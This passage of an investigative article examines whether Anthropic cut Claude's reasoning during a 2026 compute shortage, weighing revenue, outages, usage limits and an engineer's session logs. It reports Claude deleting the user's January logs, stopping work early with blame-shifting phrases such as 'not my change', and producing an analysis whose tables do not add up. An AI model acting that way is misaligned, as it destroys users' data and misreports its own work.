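InfoQ mentions another possible omission. Reddit users complained that Claude Code passed subtasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected. InfoQ does not report that this changed in the spring, so it could explain some bad answers without explaining a decline.

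The guide Anthropic published with Opus 4.7 on 16 April does not explain the turns without reasoning either. It describes adaptive thinking as meaningfully improved and the new model as "less prone to overthinking", which is the opposite problem. Cherny's remedy did not work on Opus 4.7, which had no fixed thinking budget. Anthropic advised users who wanted more thinking to ask for it in the prompt.

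Complaints about too little thinking continued with Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model a substantial improvement overall but attributed many of its weak results to how Anthropic had implemented adaptive thinking. On a test of finding details in very long texts, it scored 59.2 percent, compared with 91.9 percent for Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz believed the older model had done so well by using a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 did not allow. He also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked Opus 4.7 to identify the author of an unpublished text she had written. With maximum thinking through the API, it succeeded five times out of five. In the chat product, where the model decided how long to think, it was unreliable and sometimes got the answer only after she pressed it to think more.

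## How short of computing capacity Anthropic was

When Anthropic announced a deal with Amazon on 20 April, three days before the postmortem, it acknowledged that its growth placed "an inevitable strain on our infrastructure". It said consumer growth in particular had "impacted reliability and performance" for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours.

Anthropic did not explain what it meant by "performance". The word most naturally refers to slow or failed responses, since it appeared next to "reliability" in an announcement about infrastructure. It could also cover worse answers, but nine days earlier Shihipar had denied that Anthropic degrades its models to serve demand.

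There is good evidence that chips were scarce across the industry in spring 2026 and that Anthropic itself was short of computing capacity. These shortages gave Anthropic a motive to reduce Claude's thinking, but evidence of them cannot show that the company did so for that reason.

### Demand

On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced that its run-rate revenue, the current pace of sales projected over a year, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, puts run-rate revenue at $14 billion in February. About three quarters of the increase therefore came between February and early April, when complaints about Claude Code spread. Anthropic also said that the number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year had doubled to over 1,000 in less than two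 months.

OpenAI's revenue chief disputed Anthropic's revenue figures (Nusca, 2026, *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections*). Anthropic's later accounts show revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, $11.6 billion of it in the second quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter. The annual rate was therefore about $19 billion in the first quarter and $46 billion in the second, so a rate of $30 billion around the end of the first quarter is credible. The two companies count revenue differently, and Anthropic's total might be lower under OpenAI's rules, but it would still have risen steeply.

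Revenue is only a rough guide to server load, because a surge of subscribers or free users can use much of the server capacity while adding little to sales. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from enterprise customers who pay by use, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Anthropic had such a surge. Nolan cites an estimate by the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb that the Claude app had 20 million monthly users by the end of February and that user growth more than doubled in March. Some of the new users had left ChatGPT to support Anthropic after the Trump administration designated the company a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models.

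### The market for chips

Renting more chips at short notice was becoming expensive. The Decoder reported in April that an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its latest generation, cost $4.08, up 48 percent from $2.75 two months earlier. The figures are spot-market prices from the Ornn Compute Price Index, meaning customers rent chips at the going rate without a long contract.

Ornn's index measures rental prices, so it does not show how busy Anthropic's servers were. The Blackwell price also leaves out Google's TPUs and the more than one million Amazon Trainium2 chips on which Anthropic trains and runs Claude. But the price rise suggests that Anthropic would have struggled to relieve a shortage in March by buying more capacity.

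The Decoder's summary gives other signs that the whole industry was short of computing capacity. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, had raised its prices by more than 20 percent in late 2025 and now required smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said buyers had already claimed the electric power available through 2026. The load on OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion by the end of March. OpenAI decided to close its video generator, Sora, partly to free chips for coding and enterprise products.

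Several of Anthropic's rivals openly rationed usage that spring. GitHub set new limits on its coding assistant Copilot, citing rapid growth and intensive use. The coding tool Windsurf replaced credits with daily and weekly quotas, and OpenAI began to charge enterprise users of its coding agent Codex by the token. None of these measures reduces a model's reasoning effort on a given request.

### Outages

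Anthropic's outages had been accumulating since mid-February, according to the Wall Street Journal, so they began before the company lowered the default effort in early March. David Hsu, the founder of the software platform Retool, said he preferred Opus 4.6 but had moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down.

On its public status page, Anthropic (2026) reported each service's uptime over the 90 days to 31 March. By 26 August, it was reporting higher uptime (Anthropic, 2026). The table converts both sets of figures into the equivalent hours of complete outage.

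| Service | 90 days to 31 March | 90 days to 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 98.89% (24 hours) | 99.36% (14 hours) |
| Claude API | 99.04% (21 hours) | 99.46% (12 hours) |
| Claude Code | 99.27% (16 hours) | 99.38% (13 hours) |

Established cloud providers usually aim for 99.99 percent uptime, which allows about 13 minutes of outage in 90 days. Anthropic fell far short of that in both periods. Its website and API improved a good deal between March and August, as expected if new servers had relieved a shortage. Claude Code improved much less, so a lack of servers was probably not the main cause of its outages.

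The individual incidents also appear to have had a mixture of causes. Anthropic posted incidents on 12 of the 15 days from 17 to 31 March, but these included broken logins and a faulty desktop app release, which have no obvious connection to a chip shortage. On 27 March, Opus 4.6 returned an unusually high number of errors for almost seven hours. The errors began at midnight in California and ended less than two hours into the daily peak. Overload would more likely have caused errors that began during the peak and ended after it.

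Two large outages in April involved logins. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026) reports that on 15 April, Claude Code users who had already logged in could keep working, but others could not log in. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) reports that a 78-minute outage on 28 April caused authentication errors for API and Claude Code requests. Rapid growth can also strain a login system, but adding GPUs would not fix it. The outages show that Anthropic's service was struggling, but they are weaker evidence that it was short of chips.

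### Limits at peak hours

Anthropic's changes to its usage limits are better evidence, because they targeted particular hours. According to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), the company doubled the five-hour allowance on its free, Pro, Max and Team plans from 13 to 28 March, except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. The American working morning overlaps with the European afternoon during those hours, and the promotion gave users a reason to work at other times.

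On 26 March, while the promotion was still running, Anthropic tightened the limits for those same six hours. Free, Pro and Max users used up their five-hour allowance faster during the peak, but their weekly allowance stayed the same. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Shihipar expected about 7 percent of users to hit limits they would otherwise have avoided. Pro subscribers were the most affected, while only about 2 percent of users on the largest Max plan would notice a difference.

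Those 7 percent were presumably among the heaviest users, so Anthropic could have saved well over 7 percent of all tokens. Because the weekly allowance did not change, a subscriber could still do as much work in a week by moving some of it to the evening. Anthropic was therefore short of computing capacity mainly during about 30 of the week's 168 hours.

A lower default effort level reduces thinking at all hours, so it is a poorly targeted way to relieve a shortage at peak hours. But Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) points out that the same finite compute also trains the next models, so the compute saved at night could still be useful.

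In the week of the postmortem, Anthropic also tried restricting who could use Claude Code. Its pricing page showed some visitors a $20 Pro plan that no longer included the tool. The company's head of growth described this as a test on around 2 percent of new sign-ups and said usage had "changed fundamentally" since Anthropic designed the plans. The aim could have been to conserve computing capacity, but also to stop losing money on cheap subscriptions.

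### A competitor's verdict

OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo, first reported by CNBC, that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough compute and was "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve" than its competitors. Anthropic declined to answer CNBC's questions about the memo.

The memo's author worked for Anthropic's main competitor and had an incentive to make Anthropic look unreliable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the same comparison to its investors that month, as Anthropic gained ground and considered going public. The memo's phrase "smaller curve" compares the two companies' total capacity. A company can have fewer chips than its rival and still have enough for its own customers, so the phrase would not prove a shortage even if it were accurate.

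The charge that Anthropic bought too little computing capacity has some independent support. Nolan notes that Anthropic had announced fewer multibillion-dollar deals for data centre capacity than some of its rivals, and thinks it probably faced tighter constraints than they did.

It is less clear whether this was a mistake. Kahn notes that ordering too much capacity was also risky, because Anthropic owes cloud companies much of what it has promised them however little its customers use, while many of those customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic had ordered enough chips in 2025 for revenue to triple in a few months, and revenue had only doubled, the unused capacity could have been ruinous. On 6 April, Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called the company's approach to building infrastructure "disciplined", and such an approach is likely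 to leave a company short of capacity when demand grows faster than it planned for.

### New capacity and higher limits

Anthropic announced three large compute deals between early April and early May.

| Announced | Supplier | Size | When it adds capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts, later given as 5 | From 2027 |
| 20 April | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Some by the end of June, nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
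| 6 May | SpaceX | Over 300 megawatts, or more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs | Within a month |

Companies measure these deals in electric power because it limits how many chips a data centre can run. The lower figure for the first deal comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026), and the higher one from Anthropic's list a month later. Whichever figure is right, the deal could not shorten waits for programmers using Claude in April 2026.

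The SpaceX deal was by far the smallest of the three but eased the shortage soonest. Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's AI business no longer needed for training. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Musk had publicly called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year. Anthropic still rented from this competitor, which suggests that it needed chips quickly and had few other places to get them.

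On the day it announced its SpaceX agreement, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise customers. It also removed the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max and raised the API limits for its Opus models. It wrote that the agreement and its other recent deals had allowed it to raise the limits. That statement is the clearest link in the dispute between capacity and what users received. If more chips allowed Anthropic to raise the limits, a shortage of chips was at least part of the reason it had kept them lower.

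The reset of 23 April, by contrast, gave every subscriber a one-time fresh allowance, and Nolan presents it as a response to complaints. Anthropic did not connect it with new capacity, and the peak-hour reduction remained in force for another 13 days.

Extra capacity was still expensive and in demand after the limits rose. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Rijo reports that this spending was the larger of two main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. A company rarely pays such a premium unless it needs capacity sooner than its existing contracts can provide.

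The warnings in Anthropic's listing documents are less useful as evidence. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and quoted in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), states that the company depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" in an "intensely competitive" market. The filing also warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply Anthropic and compete with it, could put their own needs first. Companies going public must list what might go wrong, so these passages describe a continuing risk and not the state of the servers in March. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, which had reached about $895 billion by the amended filing of 2 November, don't show the state of the servers either, because they measure how much compute the company expected to need over many years.

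### Research and customers

Kahn reports, citing the listing documents, that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026. It spent about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models.

Customers therefore waited partly because Anthropic gave so much of its capacity to research, not only because of a physical limit. Moving a tenth of its research spending to serving customers would have raised spending on serving them by 40 percent. This would have been harder in practice, because some chips suit training better than serving, and a half-year total doesn't show how many were available on a weekday morning in March. But Anthropic trains and runs Claude on the same kinds of hardware and has built software that decides which chips handle which work, so it had some freedom to choose.

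These figures slightly support the suspicion that Anthropic moved compute from Claude's users to Mythos. Research took the larger share, which is consistent with such a move, but the figures do not show that this share grew in February or March, when thinking allegedly fell.

The $2.4 billion in serving costs was 135 percent more than a year earlier, while revenue had grown by 1,300 percent. Each dollar spent on serving customers therefore brought in about six times as much revenue as before. Better software, cheaper chips and a shift toward more profitable customers could all have contributed. So could shorter thinking on subscription plans, which lowers costs without changing the fee. The ratio fits the scarcity theory, but it fits ordinary efficiency improvements equally well, and much else about Anthropic's business changed during the year.

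### Open limits and hidden rationing

Anthropic openly rationed use of Claude, including through peak-hour limits. Whether this makes it more likely that the company also secretly rationed Claude's thinking depends on what the reader already believed. Someone who doubted that Anthropic was short of computing capacity should now think secret rationing more likely, because the peak-hour limits show a shortage serious enough for the company to give paying customers less at the hours when reducing thinking in response to load would have been most useful.

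Anthropic was also less open about the limits than it appears. PiunikaWeb reports that users complained for days without an answer until Shihipar explained the change in a thread on X, not in an official statement. If Anthropic announced this restriction late and informally, it might not announce another at all.

If Anthropic was short of computing capacity, the limits are evidence against hidden rationing, because each measure makes the other less necessary. Suppose that in the busiest hour users ask for 120 million tokens and the servers can generate only 100 million. Anthropic could close the gap by turning away a sixth of the requests or by making every response a sixth shorter. If a hidden mechanism were already shortening Claude's thinking whenever the servers filled up, Anthropic would have had less reason to introduce limits that angered its customers.

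This objection holds only if one measure was enough. If users had asked for 150 million tokens, Anthropic might have needed both. The frequent outages don't settle whether a system was shortening thinking under load. Such a system should have prevented some failures, but many of the failures had nothing to do with load.

Usage limits also save some of the computing that shorter thinking would save. Thinking counts toward the limit, so the limit caps the total computing Anthropic has to provide to each user who regularly reaches it, whatever the effort level.

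The timing raises problems for both sides. Anthropic lowered the default effort level in early March, more than a week before the off-peak promotion and three weeks before it tightened the peak-hour limits. If it wanted to save computing capacity, it began with the measure that users were least likely to notice. But Pro and Max subscribers had high effort back as the default on 22 April, two weeks before Anthropic lifted the limits. During those two weeks, the company was still short enough of capacity to restrict their peak-hour use, yet it let Claude think longer on each request.

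## What one team's session logs show about thinking and server load

Anthropic's shortage of capacity gave it a reason to shorten Claude's thinking, but only records of that thinking can show whether it became shorter, and whether it did so at busy hours. The best-known analysis of such records is a complaint that Stella Laurenzo of AMD filed on GitHub on 2 April. Axios quoted her statement that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering".

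### Vanik's logs and Claude's analysis

Ben Vanik, who works on the compiler project IREE, supplied the logs. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), he explained that Claude had produced the report from his data. A closing note identifies the model as Opus 4.6, the one whose quality was in dispute.

Claude Code saves each session on the user's disk as a file that lists every prompt, reply, tool call and block of thinking. Claude analysed 6,852 of these files, dated 30 January to 1 April, from four of Vanik's projects. They contained 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command.

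*Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineering post about the episode, mentions that several commenters refused to trust an analysis by a supposedly broken model. The post defends the report because a human built the data pipeline and counting tool calls is mechanical. That is a fair defence of the counts, which Vanik could repeat with another tool, but it is weaker for the text around them. For example, the report gives a total of 173 alerts from a script meant to detect lazy behaviour, but its breakdown by type adds up to 149 and its breakdown by day to 176. Errors of this size don't change the conclusions, but they suggest that nobody checked the tables closely.

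### Estimating thinking from signatures

Thinking redaction removed the text of Claude's thinking from new logs between 5 and 12 March, so the report estimated its length from signatures, which stayed in the logs. A signature is a coded string that the server attaches to each thinking block. Vanik still had both the signature and the text for 7,146 blocks. Their lengths had a correlation of 0.971, which means that signature length accounts for about 94 percent of the variation in text length.

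The report's tables imply a fixed rate of about 2.65 signature characters for each character of thinking. For example, a signature of 1,560 characters gives an estimate of 589 characters of thinking.

This is a good proxy with two weaknesses. A few very long blocks can produce a high correlation even if the estimates for short blocks are poor, and most of the report's medians fall among the short blocks. The method also assumes that the servers built signatures the same way before and after redaction. Neither weakness affects the February figures much, because the logs contained the text of every thinking block until 4 March, and Vanik could check the estimates against it.

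That also weakens Anthropic's replies. Cherny suspected that the analysis had mistaken hidden thinking for missing thinking, but in February none of it was hidden. According to VentureBeat, Shihipar said on 11 April that changes to thinking summaries had affected how some users measured Claude's thinking. This could well be true of users who counted visible text, but it would apply to measurements based on signatures only if the signatures had changed too.

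### When thinking became shorter

| Period | Estimated median thinking per block | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February (baseline) | about 2,200 characters | |
| Late February | about 720 | −67% |
| 1 to 5 March | about 560 | −75% |
| From 12 March | about 600 | −73% |

In English prose, 2,200 characters is roughly 370 words and 600 characters is roughly 100.

Anthropic lowered the default effort level on 3 or 4 March. By then, median thinking length in these logs had already fallen by 1,480 characters, 90 percent of the total fall of 1,640. The lower default, the only reduction in thinking that Anthropic acknowledges, can therefore explain at most about a tenth of the decline.

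The lower default may not explain even that much. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo told Cherny that her team had been running Claude Code at max effort for some time and that it had not helped. If the team used max throughout March, the lower default did not affect it, and a median of 600 characters is surprisingly low for that setting. But the essay does not give the date of the change.

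The switch to adaptive thinking fits the timing much better than the lower default does. Cherny dates the switch to 9 February, the day after the baseline period ends, so every later figure in the table comes from the new mode. A shortage of computing capacity also fits, because Anthropic's outages began to accumulate in mid-February. The dates are evidence against the lower default as the main cause, but they don't show whether the new mode worked badly or Anthropic was saving capacity.

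### Many short blocks or one long one

The median length of a thinking block doesn't measure how much Claude thinks on a task. *Thinking Depth Regression* notes that turning off adaptive thinking on Opus 4.6 also removes interleaved thinking, in which the model thinks between tool calls as well as before the first one. Adaptive thinking could therefore have added many short blocks to Vanik's logs.

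Suppose that in the old mode Claude thought once, for 2,200 characters, and then took five steps. In the new mode it might think for 1,500 characters before the first step and 400 before each of the other four. Its total thinking would rise to 3,100 characters, but the median block would shrink to 400. These numbers are invented, and Vanik's logs may not look like this. The report gives only medians per block, not the total for each task or user prompt, which would have shown whether Claude was thinking less overall.

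Opus 4.6 also allowed longer sessions. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model accepted up to 1 million tokens of context, five times as many as Opus 4.5. Thinking per request tends to fall as a conversation grows, so a user who used the extra context would see shorter thinking blocks even if Anthropic had not reduced the model's reasoning effort.

A second set of personal logs makes the change of model a less convincing explanation. *Claude Code EAP Report* (Christie, 2026) compared 1,900 tasks on Opus 4.5 with 937 on Opus 4.6, all from one user's Claude Code sessions. Opus 4.6 thought on 59 percent of tasks, compared with 75 percent for Opus 4.5, but when it did think, it wrote an average of 4,067 characters instead of 2,578. Averaged over all tasks, Opus 4.6 wrote about 2,400 characters of thinking per task and Opus 4.5 wrote about 1,930.

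On this user's complex tasks, which are closest to Vanik's work, Opus 4.6 thought 94 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for its predecessor. It also read more before editing, using 35 percent of its tool calls for research, compared with 28 percent. Vanik's logs instead show shorter thinking and less reading.

The two sets of logs may not conflict. Christie counts thinking per task, which avoids the problem of many short blocks. Christie's Opus 4.6 data also cover only 3 to 16 February. Leaving aside the first days, which have little data, reading in Vanik's logs fell most sharply in the week that began on 16 February. If Anthropic changed something on its servers in mid-February, Christie's study would have ended too early to detect it. Christie treats all the findings as anecdotal because they come from one person and the Opus 4.6 tasks cover a single fortnight.

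### Reading less and editing more

The report's other main finding is that the number of files Claude read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. This measure does not depend on signatures.

| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar | 24 Mar to 1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
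| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it has to guess at the surrounding code. The report describes Claude inserting new declarations between a function and its documentation comment because it did not know where the comment ended. Whole-file rewrites also rose from 4.9 percent of Claude's changes in the first period to 10 percent in the third.

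According to the report, shallow thinking caused all this. A model that thinks for longer can plan which files to read, recall the project's rules and check its work instead of taking the easiest next step. This explanation is plausible, and the timing supports it. Files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, the same month that the thinking blocks shortened.

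In March, estimated thinking held steady or rose slightly, from about 560 characters at the start of the month to 600 after 12 March, while user interruptions tripled and then almost doubled again. Something other than reduced thinking must have made the sessions worse, or made Vanik less patient with them. One possible cause, from 26 March, is the bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning. Another is the way Vanik was using Claude Code.

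### Problems with the comparison

Vanik wrote that Claude had deleted his January logs, which contained the bulk of his work, so his baseline for the good period covers only two weeks and relatively few edits. In those weeks Claude made 72 edits to files it had not read, which the report gives as 6.2 percent of all edits, so the total was about 1,160 (72 ÷ 0.062). The same calculation for 8 to 23 March gives about 14,900 (5,028 ÷ 0.337). A few unusual sessions could shift the baseline percentage a good deal but would hardly affect the March one.

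The February logs also seem to have gaps. The report lists 5,608 user prompts that month but only 1,498 API requests, although every prompt needs at least one request. Missing data must therefore explain part of the 80-fold rise in requests that the report gives for March.

Vanik's work also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. Early in March he began running five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. One of these, a system of cooperating agents called Bureau, accounted for a quarter of March's requests. A project that has moved from investigation to construction needs more edits and fewer reads, whichever model is used.

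About 26 percent of the March requests came from subagents, helper agents that Claude starts for research or review. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent then edits it, a count based on the main agent's history would record an edit without a read. The report does not explain how such cases were counted. Vanik could have removed much of this uncertainty by comparing sessions from a single project, run the same way before and after mid-February.

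Laurenzo responded to the charge that the work had changed by saying the logs came from a "very consistent, high complexity work environment", as quoted by Claw Times. That is hard to reconcile with the expansion in March, but the report contains a better answer. After 8 March, Vanik gave up most of his parallel sessions and went back to supervising Claude closely. If the expansion had caused the decline, going back should have reversed at least some of it. Instead, files read per edit continued to fall, to 1.7 in the week of 16 March and 1.6 in the week of 30 March. The expansion also came too late to explain the fall in February, which made up most of the decline.

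Closer supervision helps explain the interruptions. A programmer watching one session will stop it more often than one who has left ten running unattended, even if the agent makes the same mistakes.

### The script that counted lazy behaviour

Vanik's stop hook, a script that runs whenever Claude tries to end its turn, searches Claude's last message for phrases such as "not my change", "should I continue" and "good stopping point". If it finds one, it blocks Claude from stopping and sends an instruction to continue. It did this 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and, according to the report, never before.

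Vanik wrote the hook because Claude had begun to use these phrases, and he added each phrase after a specific incident. A script built in response to a fault will naturally find more of that fault after its creation than before. The count of zero for the earlier weeks may only mean that the hook did not exist yet. The count would be more informative if Vanik had run the finished list of phrases over his old session files, but the report does not mention such a check.

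*Thinking Depth Regression* states that the hook had no false positives, a claim the report itself does not make. The script searches for the words "existing bug" anywhere in the message, so it would fire even if Claude correctly said it had fixed an existing bug. The hook also changed the sessions it was measuring, because each time it fired, Claude had to keep working, sometimes under the instruction that "NOTHING IS PRE-EXISTING" and that any failing test was its own fault. That could have produced extra edits, and extra interruptions from Vanik, after 8 March.

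Some retellings misreported the figures. VentureBeat describes a popular post on X that presented the 67 percent fall in estimated thinking as a measure of how much "dumber" Claude had become. *Thinking Depth Regression* states that Claude's use of the word "simplest" rose by 642 percent. In the report, that figure refers to Vanik's own prompts, where the word went from almost never appearing to appearing rarely. Claude's use of it rose by 74 percent, from 2.7 to 4.7 times per 1,000 tool calls.

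Even with these faults, the logs are good evidence that Claude Code worked differently for Vanik after mid-February and that its thinking blocks were much shorter. They are weaker evidence that it thought less in total, and even weaker evidence that shorter thinking caused the trouble in March.

### Thinking by hour of the day

If Anthropic rationed thinking according to load, Claude should have thought least when the servers were busiest. The most direct test of this published in the dispute is in an appendix to the report, which sorts the thinking blocks by Pacific time.

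| | 30 January to 7 March | 8 March to 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Median thinking, 9am to 5pm | 553 characters | 589 characters |
| Median thinking, 6pm to 5am | 607 characters | 485 characters |
| Off-peak compared with work hours | 9.8% higher | 17.7% lower |
| Longest hourly median divided by shortest | 2.6 | 8.8 |

In the earlier period, Claude thought more outside work hours than during them, as would be expected under rationing, and the difference was 9.8 percent. After 8 March, when rationing had supposedly become severe, the difference reversed. The report acknowledges that this contradicts the hypothesis. It relies instead on the last row of the table, where thinking goes from varying little through the day to varying a great deal, and calls this "consistent with a load-sensitive allocation system". *Thinking Depth Regression* repeats the 8.8-fold figure as a sign of such a system.

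The figure depends on one hour with almost no data. The longest median signature after 8 March is 8,680 characters, at 1am, and it comes from 13 thinking blocks. The shortest is 988, at 7pm, from 1,031 blocks. Two hours have fewer than 100 blocks, 1am and 6am. Without them the longest median is 2,616, at 11pm:

- As reported, after 8 March: 8,680 ÷ 988 = 8.8
- Without the two thin hours: 2,616 ÷ 988 = 2.6
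- As reported, before 8 March: 2,648 ÷ 1,020 = 2.6

Without the hours that have few blocks, the spread after 8 March is the same as the one reported for the earlier period, so the well-sampled hours do not show that thinking became more variable. This result depends on the cut-off. If only 1am is excluded, the highest hour is 6am, which has 50 blocks, and the ratio is 4.6. The comparison is also imperfect because the earlier period might include hours with few blocks too, and the report does not list the hourly counts for that period.

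The table can't confirm the claim that thinking used to be generous at all hours, because it doesn't show whether time of day mattered in early February, when Claude was still thinking at length. The medians for the earlier period, 553 and 607 characters, are only about a quarter of the 2,200-character baseline, so most of those blocks must come from the weeks after thinking had already become short.

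The report also misidentifies the busy hours. It calls 5pm the worst hour, although its own table has lower medians at 7pm and 9pm. It links the evening lows to peak US internet use, but none of the three lowest hours falls within Anthropic's stated peak of 5am to 11am Pacific on weekdays.

The report's hourly figures allow a rough comparison between the correct peak window, 6am to 11am, and the rest of the day. Weighted by the number of blocks, the hourly median signature lengths average 1,573 characters in the peak and 1,507 in the other hours, excluding the 13 blocks at 1am. These lengths correspond to about 594 and 569 characters of thinking, respectively.

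The report labels every hour as winter time (PST), although American clocks went forward on 8 March, the day that divides the two periods. If its hours are an hour behind local time, the averages become 616 characters during peak hours and 567 outside them. Either way, Claude thought slightly more in Vanik's sessions during the hours when Anthropic was rationing usage.

An average of medians is a crude measure, and this one mixes weekends with weekdays. The blocks also aren't independent, since one long session can supply hundreds of them. The 1,031 blocks at 7pm come from at most 25 evenings, and the low median may only reflect what Vanik was doing on a few of those evenings.

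This test would also miss several kinds of rationing. Servers can fill up for ten minutes at a time, and an hourly median over three weeks would smooth that out. Anthropic could have cut thinking at all hours, which would leave no daily pattern, or rationed only other plans or other users. If Vanik saved his hardest problems for the morning, longer thinking on them could hide a cut at peak times. The data do count against a large, regular cut in thinking in his sessions during Anthropic's peak hours.

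### Benchmarks run by outsiders

A benchmark avoids the main weakness of personal logs because its tasks stay the same from day to day. Marginlab began one for Claude Code after Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, Marginlab runs 50 programming tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro through the ordinary Claude Code program and records how many the agent solves. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab as saying it has "no affiliation to frontier model providers".

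Fifty tasks a day is a small sample. If Claude solves about 54 percent of tasks on average, chance will usually move the daily result by no more than 13.8 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 50)). Marginlab uses the same threshold for a single day. Its threshold is 4.8 points over a week of 350 tasks and 2.3 points over 1,400 tasks, about a month.

The tracker can detect a moderate decline. In late January, when Claude Code still ran on an earlier model, qwesr123 pointed out in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4 percent over the previous month. When Laurenzo's complaint spread in April, *The Claude Code Nerf* reported that the tracker's status was "Nominal". A collapse on the scale Vanik described would have been obvious if it had affected the tracker's tasks.

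The decline might not have affected benchmark scores. The same essay cites Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem, in which the company said its tests had missed an earlier decline because Claude often recovers from individual mistakes. Benchmarks record only whether the final code passes, so they don't count the wrong turns along the way, which add up for a programmer over a session lasting hours. Each benchmark task presumably also starts a fresh session, so the bug that affected sessions idle for more than an hour would never appear.

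The result is more informative about the lower default. Marginlab's tasks are hard enough to separate models. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports baselines on the same benchmark of about 54 percent for Opus 4.6 and 65 percent for Opus 4.7. Brown sells access to competing models and has an interest in showing that any of them can drift. If Marginlab used the standard settings, it switched to medium effort along with everyone else in March, and a normal status in April would suggest that lower effort lowered scores by only a few points on self-contained tasks, much as Anthropic claimed.

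The most widely shared benchmark result, by contrast, appeared to show a decline, but it was much weaker evidence. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models invent facts, posted that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent, and called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher quoted by VentureBeat, noticed that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell from 87.6 to 85.4 percent. Most of that difference came from a single answer, and BridgeMind had not repeated the runs.

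Two smaller projects show how hard it is to collect this kind of evidence. One, *Did They Nerf Claude?*, asks Claude models 50 graduate-level science questions twice a day through Claude Code. Its maintainers removed 21 runs that had hit a usage cap or suffered partial server failures. Removing them is sensible for tracking accuracy, but it may discard runs from when the servers were overloaded, which a test of rationing would need. The questions also require no files or tools, so the results are weak evidence of how the models perform on a large codebase.

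*Introducing* (Benenson, 2026) presents Code Canary, which asks developers to rate their own sessions and publishes the results. The ratings cover real work, including long sessions that benchmarks leave out. But by April almost every Claude Code user had read that Claude was worse, and developers who have just read that may give the same code a lower score.

### What a sound test would need

*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) reports a controlled time-of-day test of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model the same physics problem ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, keeping the model version, prompt and settings constant. They graded all 6,930 answers from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.632.

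They then looked for regular cycles in the scores. They found that cycles accounted for about 20 percent of the variation between time points and together moved the average by up to 0.139. They suggest server load as a possible cause, since a provider whose servers are busy can shorten inputs or switch to a compressed version of the model.

They did not measure load, however, and the pattern was more complicated than the explanation suggests. They found cycles of about 21 and 31 hours but no significant 24-hour cycle. They interpret this as a daily rhythm whose shape changes over the week. That theory predicts cycles of 21 and 28 hours, so only the 21-hour cycle fits well. The study used a single problem, and GPT-4o did not write hidden reasoning before it answered, so it had no such reasoning to reduce. The study is useful for the Claude dispute because of its method and because it shows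 that quality can vary over time even when the user changes nothing.

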